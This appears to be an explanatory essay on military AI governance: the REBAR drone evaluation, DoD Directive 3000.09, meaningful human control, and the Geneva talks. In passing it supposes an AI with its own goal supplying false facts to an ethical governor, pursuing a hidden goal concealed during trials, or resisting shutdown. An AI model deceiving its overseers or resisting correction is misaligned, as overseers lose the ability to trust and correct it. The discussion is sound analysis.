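*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) is probably one result of ASIMOV. DARPA paid for the work, and some of the researchers came from Kitware and Duality, which Duality AI (2025) had announced as partners on ASIMOV. The researchers broke the Pentagon's five AI principles down into 135 things that a simulator can check, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle. They then had a simulated drone search for military targets in 215 set-ups. It identified objects well and usually completed its mission. But even in easy conditions, it often marked targets close to civilians when it should not have, and the researchers concluded that it should not be deployed where civilians were likely to be.

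This finding is useful, and a test of mission success alone would have missed it. The scores need careful interpretation, however, because a drone can raise its score by failing a check. Each check has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and a group of checks receives the lowest difficulty among those the drone passed. In the researchers' example, a drone that passes checks rated 30, 80 and 50 scores 30. If it fails the easiest, its score rises to 50, while a separate confidence figure falls from 100 to about 67 per cent. A commander who looked only at the score would prefer the drone that failed. In their vehicle-detection example, the "ethical difficulty" also comes from rain, fog, altitude and the time of day. These conditions make it harder to see, which matters for Sharkey's first objection, but they do not make it harder to decide whether a target is worth a civilian's life.

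### Rules, people and learned values

Suppose a wounded attacker is in worse condition than a wounded soldier from the medic's own unit. A governor with the Geneva rule in its memory would require the machine to treat the attacker first. An algorithm built to match the medic's decisions would treat whichever patient the medic would. A system that learns values from behaviour, as Stuart Russell proposed, would have to infer whether a medic who favours a comrade is acting on a value or making a mistake.

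People can inspect fixed rules before a mission, but the rules don't help in cases their writers did not foresee. Matching a system's decisions to a person's can cover some of those cases, but it also copies the person's faults. Learned values might improve on both, but it is harder to know what the system has learned. The approaches can be combined. A governor could veto unlawful choices and leave the rest to a matched or learning system, because it does not depend on how the software behind it reaches decisions. The governor would still need correct facts, and a capable system with a goal of its own might have reason to supply false ones.

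### Which way "alignment" travelled

Arkin's team wrote about ethics, constraints and permission. AI researchers had been using the word "alignment" for years when DARPA used it in 2022, and VentureBeat's *DARPA seeks to better align AI with human intentions* explained the new programme in those terms. Citations document the transfer of ideas from civilian research into this military programme. Hu and colleagues contrast their method with "standard alignment approaches", such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and cite civilian research on giving AI human values. Adams and colleagues took the term "pluralistic alignment", and the idea of a model that users can steer towards different values, from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024).

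"Alignment" took on a different meaning in military research. DARPA's page for its *In the Moment* programme now describes the subject as aligning "super intelligence" to individual people, and says that earlier work concentrated on "low-stakes domains like chat". That is a fair description of much work on commercial chatbots, but not of alignment research as a whole, which was concerned with catastrophic failures before such chatbots existed. The programme's experiments used ordinary language models and measured whether their choices resembled a particular person's. They did not examine whether a model might pursue a goal that its choices concealed.

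Some ideas from this military research have been used elsewhere. *DecisionFlow* (2025), on making language models better at decisions, uses the six triage attributes as a test. The governor's influence is easier to find in machine ethics than in alignment. Arkin later adapted it to monitor conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Arkin, 2008) presented part of the design at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, where people interested in advanced AI could have heard about it, but this does not show that they used it.

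## DoD Directive 3000.09 and appropriate human judgment

*REBAR*, which tested a simulated drone, could advise against using it near civilians, but researchers do not decide which weapons the armed forces may use. In the United States, that decision falls under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The directive is internal policy, not law, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

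### Why the Pentagon wrote it

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the directive on 21 November 2012. According to CSIS, the United States was the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the directive, later annotated the current version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

The stated aim of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. A clear example is the destruction of a British Tornado in 2003 by a Patriot crew who thought they were shooting at a missile. The strike on the school in Minab is a less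 clear example because, if press reports are right, commanders meant to hit that building but were wrong about what it was.

The drafters were worried about more than bad software. The causes of failure that the Federation of American Scientists quoted from the new directive include human error, lost communications and enemy cyber attacks. The drafters set conditions for using autonomy in weapons, but they were not trying to stop the armed forces from using autonomy, which the Defense Science Board had encouraged that July.

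### Three kinds of weapon

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target:

| Category | Who selects the target | Do senior officials have to review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Yes, unless it has an exempt defensive role |
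| Other autonomous | The weapon | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force on equipment |

A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track objects, suggest targets to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself at the end of its flight. But an operator must have selected either the individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, is not a specific group. Scharre considers the definition of "specific target group", added in 2023, the most significant clarification in the revised text, because people had disagreed about how much a weapon could do before it counted as autonomous. The definition does not settle what happens if the selected tanks scatter before the weapon arrives.

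Under the directive, the operator of an operator-supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This sets a minimum standard for supervision, which the phrase "on the loop" does not. A stop button that works only once the shot is irreversible should not meet that standard, although the Pentagon decides how much damage is unacceptable.

The categories also depend on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise targets and coordinate attacks, and could plausibly carry out a whole mission alone. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Used in this way, the drone is semi-autonomous only because a rule and a software setting restrict it. Before switching such a weapon to autonomous attacks, commanders must get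 the approval that an autonomous weapon needs. In a war, they could be strongly tempted to switch without it, especially if the enemy were jamming the radio link.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive's central rule is that a weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats have defended this wording at the United Nations, where others prefer the standard of "meaningful human control".

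The Pentagon has never set a fixed meaning for "appropriate." In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the government called it a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. This flexibility is reasonable. A captain who sets the Phalanx to automatic in an empty stretch of ocean may have exercised enough judgment for every incoming missile it then engages, while a commander attacking a house in a city needs to consider that specific house. But such a flexible standard is also hard to fail, as Hawley found with a similar requirement for Patriot.

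Other parts of the directive are more concrete. A system's controls must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. Controls like these might have prevented the mistaken Patriot launch that killed Lieutenant White in 2003. The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment and ensure that they understand the system's limits.

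The directive's central rule governs how a weapon is designed, so a weapon can comply even if the people using it on a given day exercise no judgment. A separate rule requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

### Testing

Developers must test their weapons in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries and look for unanticipated behaviour. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected. Scharre notes that the 2012 version used the stronger word "ensure". In the 2023 version, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking.

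The newer wording is more realistic, since no number of successful tests can prove that a weapon will never fail. However, the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable and leaves that decision to officials. It does make the department's research chief responsible for overseeing minimum reliability thresholds.

Developers keep retraining the software in weapons that use AI, and CSIS warned in 2022 that requiring a full senior review for every update could make approval practically impossible. The 2023 version of the directive requires a new review only if changes to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take the weapon outside what officials approved before. Every later change still needs testing to check that it has not damaged critical safety features.

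Developers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't behave as intended. This requirement, like the Pentagon's principle that AI should be "governable", is about whether a correction works, not whether the system might resist it.

### Senior review

Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it before the armed forces put it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

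At the first review, the officials check seven points. Among other things, the design must allow for human judgment, keep attacks within a set time and area, and account for risks to anything that is not a target. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review, and the developers must have a plan for testing. The second review also covers seven points. By then, tests must have shown that operators can use the weapon as intended, and somebody must be ready to monitor it for changes that could cause failures.

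The main exemptions are for defence. Officials do not have to review an operator-supervised weapon if it protects a base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, from sudden or massed attacks, or if it protects an uncrewed vehicle. Either way, the weapon may select only equipment as targets, not people, but an aircraft counts as equipment even with a pilot inside. Patriot and Aegis seem to be exempt in their defensive roles, although the two Patriot accidents in 2003 killed three people. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and legal review.

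The 2023 update added the exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the exemption made an armed robot dog easier to develop, as long as the robot defended itself only against equipment. Scharre points out that this exemption, unlike the one for crewed vehicles, is not limited to sudden or massed attacks.

By 2022 no part of the Defense Department had submitted a weapon for senior review, which CSIS took as perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding the review was. The process may also have been confusing, because, as Scharre explains, the original directive did not make clear how to start a review or whom to ask whether a weapon needed one. The 2023 version names an office to receive requests and creates a working group to advise on them.

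Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has helped. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 wording, the reviewing officials apparently had to request a waiver together, but since 2023 any one of them can request one alone. Congress must now be told of every waiver.

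### Two weapons under review

Suppose an operator selects an enemy ship and fires a homing missile that switches on its seeker only when it gets close. The flight takes four minutes, and the ship can travel at 30 knots, so by then it could be up to 3.7 kilometres from where the operator saw it. If a ferry is in the same area, the missile might hit that instead.

This missile is still semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the ship. The definition expressly includes such weapons if their users follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected target. Here, users might check the surrounding water for other ships before firing. The department must record why the missile needs no senior review, both before development and before use, and then carry out its ordinary testing and legal review.

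In its autonomous mode, the Harpy, an Israeli-made loitering munition, circles over an area for up to nine hours, searching for signals that match its library of enemy radars, and then dives at the source. The operator chooses an area and a type of target but not a particular radar, so a similar weapon developed by the United States would count as autonomous under the directive. None of the exemptions would apply, because the munition attacks with explosives and does not defend a base or vehicle.

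The senior officials would have to ask whether nine hours and the size of the area fitted the commander's intentions. They would also have to ask what the munition would do if the radar stood beside a hospital, or if the enemy used a cheap transmitter as a decoy. They could then approve the munition. If engineers changed the software so that it attacked only one radar that an operator had already selected, the munition would probably become semi-autonomous and need no senior review.

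In both cases, a machine finds the target at the end of the flight. An operator who fires the missile into crowded waters may know less about what it will hit than one who sends the Harpy over a desert that is empty except for one enemy radar. The directive's boundary is useful because officials can apply it before anyone builds the weapon, but it is only a rough guide to risk.

### Common misreadings

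As the Harpy example shows, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports have often said it does. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The directive also does not require a human in the loop, though officers responsible for these weapons have said that it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS replied that Pelini was "simply wrong", and that the policy allows drone defences to engage without that authorisation and exempts them from senior review. Two months after Pelini's remark, General Mike Murray, who led the Army's modernisation command, made a similar claim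 about attacks on people.

The misreading persisted after the revision. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. This may accurately describe current practice, but the directive does not guarantee it. While Pelini's mistake might have led the Army to give up a useful defence, the official's is more likely to reassure the public, wrongly, that the directive requires a human in the loop.

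The directive is narrower than its title may suggest. It does not cover cyber capabilities, so software that chose and attacked enemy computers by itself would not need a review under it. It also excludes unarmed vehicles, even if a surveillance drone's pictures lead to a strike, and mines, which explode without an operator choosing the victim.

### Damage before anyone can intervene

In a 2016 report, "Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk", Scharre argued that people should judge an autonomous weapon partly by how much damage it could do between starting to fail and people regaining control. A person has to select each target for a semi-autonomous weapon and can stop after the first mistake, but an autonomous weapon may keep making the same mistake until somebody notices or it runs out of ammunition. If a fleet uses the same software, every weapon in it may fail at once.

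Suppose a semi-autonomous system fails in one mission in 100 and hits one wrong target before its operator stops it, while an autonomous fleet fails in one mission in 1,000 but hits 50 wrong targets each time. The fleet fails a tenth as often, but it hits five times as many wrong targets on average, 0.05 per mission compared with 0.01.

A fair comparison would also have to include human mistakes, such as when the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner. And a person who must select each target may be too slow to stop a missile attack. Scharre's argument therefore doesn't rule out all autonomous weapons, but it does show that a low failure rate is not enough evidence that one is safe, and it gives officials a reason to limit a weapon's ammunition, range and time in the air.

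The 2023 directive reflects part of this argument. The earlier version limited how long an attack could last, and the revision also limited where it could take place. Scharre reads the new paragraph as ruling out autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the revision also dropped a requirement that exempt defensive weapons be in the same place as the people they protect. Someone next to a malfunctioning gun can shut it down by hand, while a distant operator needs a working link.

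### Criticism and defence

Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons two days before the Pentagon issued the original directive. In its review of the new version, Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a process for such weapons, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns these weapons raise.

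Better testing could address some of the security concerns, but not Asaro's ethical objection to delegating the decision to kill. The accountability problem would also remain, because three officials may have approved a weapon for good reasons years before it attacks the wrong people.

Human Rights Watch argued in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the Pentagon's refusal to accept limits set by the AI company Anthropic was a clear sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. A contract dispute is only indirect evidence of how officials review weapons, but the Pentagon discloses so little about those reviews that critics have few other ways to judge them.

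Horowitz, who also co-wrote the 2024 study of automation bias, defends the directive as a responsible approach designed to adapt to new technology. In 2026 he told NOTUS that possible changes to it did not greatly worry him, because the military could be trusted to put reliability first. But commanders have a stronger incentive to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops than to avoid mistakes that harm only foreign civilians. The Army also relied on Patriot's automatic mode despite a warning from its own psychologist. Horowitz also wanted Congress to put the central role of human judgment into law, which would make the safeguard less dependent on trust.

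### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives few details of what should change. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit a broader policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable.

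As of 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no known report that the Pentagon had issued the update. The work may be late, or the department may have finished it without announcing it. The Secretary of Defense must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but the public may not hear of it. The 2023 version is the latest known public version.

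Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona had worried that the deadline was too short. In a letter to Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also suggested that an enemy might deliberately cause such an incident, for example by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, in the hope that the ally would close its bases to American forces.

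The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use many more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and for an initial operating capability by 1 October. Many of the command's drones may be unarmed or semi-autonomous, but if even a few dozen need senior review, the same small group of officials will have to examine each one twice, under pressure to move quickly.

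### The Senate's draft law

On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains that the draft would write the existing review process into law and try to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in or end its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses.

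Commanders and operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) connects this phrase with a provision from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona.

These rules could be stricter than the directive, depending on how lawyers read them. A munition like the Harpy might pass the current review although nobody could contact it in flight. If the draft requires supervision throughout an attack, that munition would be illegal. If a nine-hour self-destruct timer counts as a way to end the attack, the law might change very little. Liang notes that the committee largely supports the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons, which makes the looser reading more plausible.

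The draft is firmer about nuclear weapons and would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate one. That would rule out the machine Wiener imagined in 1960, but not an AI warning system that misidentified the rising moon as an attack and led a president to launch. The draft also omits the ban on using AI to select nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

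The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, which would consider many of the same issues when updating the directive. When Liang wrote in the summer of 2026, it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would win final passage, and their status in December is unclear. The draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check the weapons, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

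### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

People usually apply the directive to a physical system, such as an aircraft, boat or gun. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the decision to attack is moving into software that commands many such systems at once. In Ukraine, a single drone strike can require three to six people to carry out, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. Software that combined pictures, chose targets and assigned drones could do much of their work.

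Suppose such a program selects a truck and sends a drone to destroy it. The directive defines an operator as a person, so the program's choice should not count as an operator's selection, and the drone and program together would probably be autonomous under the existing text. But the drone's maker may have submitted it as semi-autonomous, assuming that a person would choose each target. Officials who examined only the drone could miss that the combined system is autonomous, particularly if the armed forces connected the drone to the program later.

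Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software directing one. This follows the logic of the directive, whose definition already depends on what a weapon does. They want the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner, and do not propose the definition as a way to slow the Pentagon down. They criticise "indefinite caution" while Russia learns from fighting in Ukraine.

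The proposal would be hard to apply because military software is rarely limited to one task. Bondar and Mande also say the new scope would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader than their definition. That could include a program that only sorts photographs, since its output can contribute to a strike. If officials had to review every such program, they might have little time left for the ones that choose targets.

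Under the narrower definition, Maven would not fall under the directive as long as a person approved each target it recommended. In that case, the directive's senior review would not have covered Maven's use in the Minab strike, even if Maven recommended the school.

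## Meaningful human control in diplomacy, philosophy and engineering

A person can approve every target that Maven recommends while knowing very little about any of them. Campaigners wanted a standard for judging the quality of human involvement. They called it "meaningful human control", a phrase that first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a small British group that campaigns against harmful weapons.

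### What Article 36 asked for

The paper came out five months after the Pentagon's directive, but it mainly responded to British policy. A minister had just promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". But British military doctrine from 2011 described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire without the supervisor's approval. According to the doctrine, this would be entirely legal if the drone's software properly applied the laws of war.

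Article 36 pointed out that the minister's promise ruled out very little, because a person always sets some of the limits of a machine's mission. For control to be meaningful, the people planning an attack would need to know enough about the area, the weapon's effects there, and why a person or system suggested a particular object as a target. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack would have to answer for the result. If the press accounts of the Minab strike are right, people started that attack without the information they needed.

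Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over "individual attacks". One attack may include several targets, but a single approval should not cover a series of attacks that each need separate consideration. Others soon dropped this qualification. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people might mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks. A navy that maintains its Phalanx guns well and decides when to switch them on controls the weapon system, even though nobody controls each burst of fire. Diplomats could therefore all support meaningful human control while disagreeing about whether the Phalanx is under such control.

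### Judgment or control

The United States preferred the term "judgment" to "control". In a paper for the 2018 Geneva talks, American officials argued that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, by reflexively approving whatever strikes the weapon recommended. They also argued that automation can help carry out a human judgment, as when a missile steers itself to the target a commander chose.

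Both points are fair, but the choice of word affects when a person has to be involved. A commander can exercise judgment before launch and have no control afterwards. Sending a Harpy to search an area for nine hours might therefore satisfy the American standard. It would satisfy Article 36's standard only if launching the munition counts as starting the attack and the commander knows enough about everything it might find.

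Article 36 was flexible about the wording, and later listed "appropriate" and "human judgement" among the terms people used for the same or similar ideas. The more important disagreement was over who would decide how much human control was enough. Under the directive, Pentagon officials decide, whereas Article 36 wanted a treaty that would bind every country that joined it.

### Would a sling pass?

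Horowitz and Scharre (2015), who both worked on the US directive, examined the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, written for the think tank CNAS. They objected that strict definitions would rule out weapons that armies have used for thousands of years. Their main example was a 2014 proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which required a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and some means of quickly suspending the attack. This would rule out firing a catapult over a wall, because the user lacks that awareness, and slinging a stone, because the user has no means of suspending the attack.

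Modern weapons raise the same difficulty. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers for information. At least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could engage incoming missiles or aircraft on their own under human supervision, and few people had objected to them.

Horowitz and Scharre still thought that the word "meaningful" excluded some kinds of human control, such as a person in a room pressing a button to fire a weapon whenever a light comes on, without knowing anything about the target. They concluded that operators need to make informed, conscious decisions and have enough information to ensure that an attack is lawful. Designers must also have tested the weapon and made it controllable, and operators must have had proper training. This definition allows weapons that nobody can recall,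 provided the people who launch them understand how they will behave.

The objection works well against a demand for full awareness, but it is weaker against Article 36, which asked only for "adequate" information, a standard that Horowitz and Scharre accepted. The comparison with a sling is also limited, because a stone cannot pick a different target after it leaves the sling. Armed forces' existing use of a weapon does not show that they control it well, since Patriot was an accepted weapon when it destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003.

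Horowitz and Scharre also identified a disagreement about the legal purpose of meaningful human control. Some people saw it as a way to make sure weapons comply with the existing laws of war. Others wanted it to be a new legal requirement, so that a weapon could comply with every existing rule and still be illegal. Horowitz and Scharre did not take a side in the primer, and CNAS (2015) told a UN meeting that its analysis did not settle whether countries should adopt the concept.

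### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply the missing theory. They started from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for what they do. It holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may not meet the first requirement, because they may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. The second may rule out someone under hypnosis, who may act for reasons that belong to another person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a machine as part of the process by which people act, and adapted both requirements to it.

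Their first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, much as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature. For example, if a commander would not attack a building with children in it, a system that tracks this reason must be able to tell whether children are inside and must hold fire if they are.

A system can produce good results while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking therefore depends on what a system would do in circumstances that have not arisen, which makes it hard to test.

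The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the driver's decision to drink before driving. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

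Tracing can fail even if an organisation has all the necessary knowledge and has assigned every duty. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Nobody both understands the weapon and feels answerable for it, so it is not under meaningful human control.

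### A weapon and a car

Suppose a commander sends a Harpy to destroy enemy radars. If the enemy parks a radar beside a hospital, the commander has a strong reason to call off the attack, but the munition will still dive, so it fails to track the commander's reasons. The same munition might meet the tracking condition over an empty desert, because the situations it cannot handle do not arise there. To satisfy tracing, the commander must know how the munition recognises radars and what might fool it, and must expect to answer for what it hits.

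Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that an official procedure can guarantee this understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone, including whether the enemy could tamper with the software, whether staff could deactivate the drone immediately, and how well the staff had been trained. A general may be formally required to consider all of this but be unable to do so.

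A self-driving car has to respond to different reasons. It should follow traffic law and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but not necessarily its driver's personal view of them. If the driver wants to speed through a village and the car prevents it, the car may still be tracking the relevant reasons, which here are the legislators'.

In 2016 a driver died after a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white lorry for part of the sky. This was a failure of tracking, since everyone involved had reason to want the car to brake. Whether tracing also failed depends on who understood that the car could make this mistake, and whether they accepted responsibility for preventing the consequences. Better software is one possible remedy. Planners could also give automated cars separate lanes, so that they rarely meet traffic they cannot handle, and licensing authorities could train drivers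 to supervise them.

### Objections and replies

Peter Asaro had argued that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagreed, because people can be responsible for effects that are distant in time and space. They also rejected the opposite view, from the legal scholar Mark Roorda, that NATO's targeting procedures are enough to keep autonomous weapons under control. They thought the robots of the time would fail the tracking condition if allowed to start attacks unsupervised in an unpredictable environment.

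Tracking and tracing show only how somebody could remain responsible for a delegated decision to kill. They do not answer Asaro's objection, which the Holy See shares, to delegating that decision.

A more awkward objection is that a war criminal can have meaningful human control. If a commander deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack, the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, and responsibility traces back to the commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and reply that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good but not sufficient. That is reasonable, since the commander in this case is easy to blame, but campaigners therefore cannot rely on the concept alone to prevent atrocities.

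The theory also leaves open whose reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. An engineer needs these answers before building anything, though the theory's defenders can say that any theory would have to leave such moral questions to be settled case by case. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tried to make the framework easier to apply, beginning with an ambiguity in existing accounts of it.

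### Four properties for engineers

A larger team at Delft, including van den Hoven, tried to turn the two conditions into something engineers could use. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed four properties and illustrated them with a self-driving car and with software that scores job applicants from video interviews.

A system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets out where people ought to use it as well as where it can work. The interview software may be able to score any applicant who has a camera, but an employer might decide not to use it for people whose disabilities affect their facial expressions. The people and the AI also need compatible representations of the situation and of each other's abilities. Nobody is steering if the driver thinks the car is doing it while the car's software treats the driver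 as in control.

The third property is that people should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. The Patriot crews in 2003 had the authority to overrule the software but little ability to do so. A manager who signs off on the interview software's recommendations without assessing the applicants is in a similar position.

Finally, the AI's actions should be clearly linked to the decisions of people who know they are responsible. Designers and users should record those decisions, so that investigators can work back from an outcome to the choices behind it. This would help in a case like Minab. But a record that a manager approved something doesn't prove that the manager understood it.

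Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard all four properties as necessary but possibly not sufficient, even together. They arrived at the properties through discussion and did not test them on a working system. They also give no general way to decide how much of each is enough. Engineers could use the properties as a checklist for finding serious gaps, but not to certify that a car or weapon is under meaningful human control.

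### Tracking compared with alignment

Tracking and alignment address a similar problem. The wolf classifier had learned a substitute for what its makers wanted, much as Wiener's war-game machine might win on points even if the country was lost. But alignment concerns the AI system's goals, while tracking concerns how people, machines and their surroundings behave together. A navy can improve tracking by keeping an automatic gun away from airliners, without changing the gun's software.

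A system that behaved well in trials while pursuing a different goal from the intended one would fail the tracking condition, because the condition also covers untested situations. Discovering such a hidden goal is one of the hardest problems in alignment research, and the condition does not help with it. An aligned system could also fail the tracing condition, since it could do exactly what its users want even though nobody understands what it is capable of.

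Tracking also partly overlaps with corrigibility. If the relevant people have good reason to switch a system off and it resists, it is not responding to their reasons. But the relevant people may not be the ones operating it. A car that prevented a drunk driver from disabling its brakes could satisfy tracking even though it resisted its user.

Researchers in the two fields have borrowed from each other. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an early agenda for AI safety, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) included "control" as a research area and defined it as enabling meaningful human control over an AI system once it is running. They summarised the problem as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" For vehicles and weapons, they discussed keeping a human in or on the loop, citing UNIDIR's work and the four-stage model of automation by Parasuraman,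 Sheridan and Wickens. For more advanced AI, they cited the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues on corrigibility.

There were also links through people and money. Russell and colleagues thanked Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, for feedback and cited Roff's work. Roff then helped Article 36 develop its ideas, as Moyes (2016) acknowledges in *Key elements of meaningful human control*. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety funder led by Max Tegmark, paid for that collaboration. In the other direction, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggested using value alignment methods, including the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning that Russell's group had developed, to help AI systems represent human reasons. They cautioned that such methods probably could not infer people's preferences from behaviour alone, because people do not plan as rationally as the methods assume.

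These transfers are documented, but the phrase "meaningful human control" came from arms-control campaigners, not from military research. The citation of the four-stage model is a more direct link to automation research partly funded by the Navy, though Russell and colleagues used the model only to explain where a human might stand in relation to the loop.

### The Geneva talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Meaningful human control was a major theme from the first meeting. In 2019 the member countries endorsed a principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that international consensus went no further,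 because even supporters of meaningful human control disagreed about what it should require.

Meanwhile, governments tried adjectives other than "meaningful". UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* reports that Britain declared weapons unacceptable if they selected and attacked targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". By December 2025 the governmental experts conducting the talks had provisionally settled on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, but omits "meaningful".

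The experts' draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is more specific about how countries should achieve this. A person should assess the legal obligations. Commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, for instance through machine learning during an operation, without human intervention. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself.

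The last measure would apparently allow a munition that nobody can call back, as long as it has a self-destruct mechanism. The draft also says only that countries "should" take these measures, whereas it prohibits weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. The experts had agreed that no part of the draft would be final until they had settled all of it.

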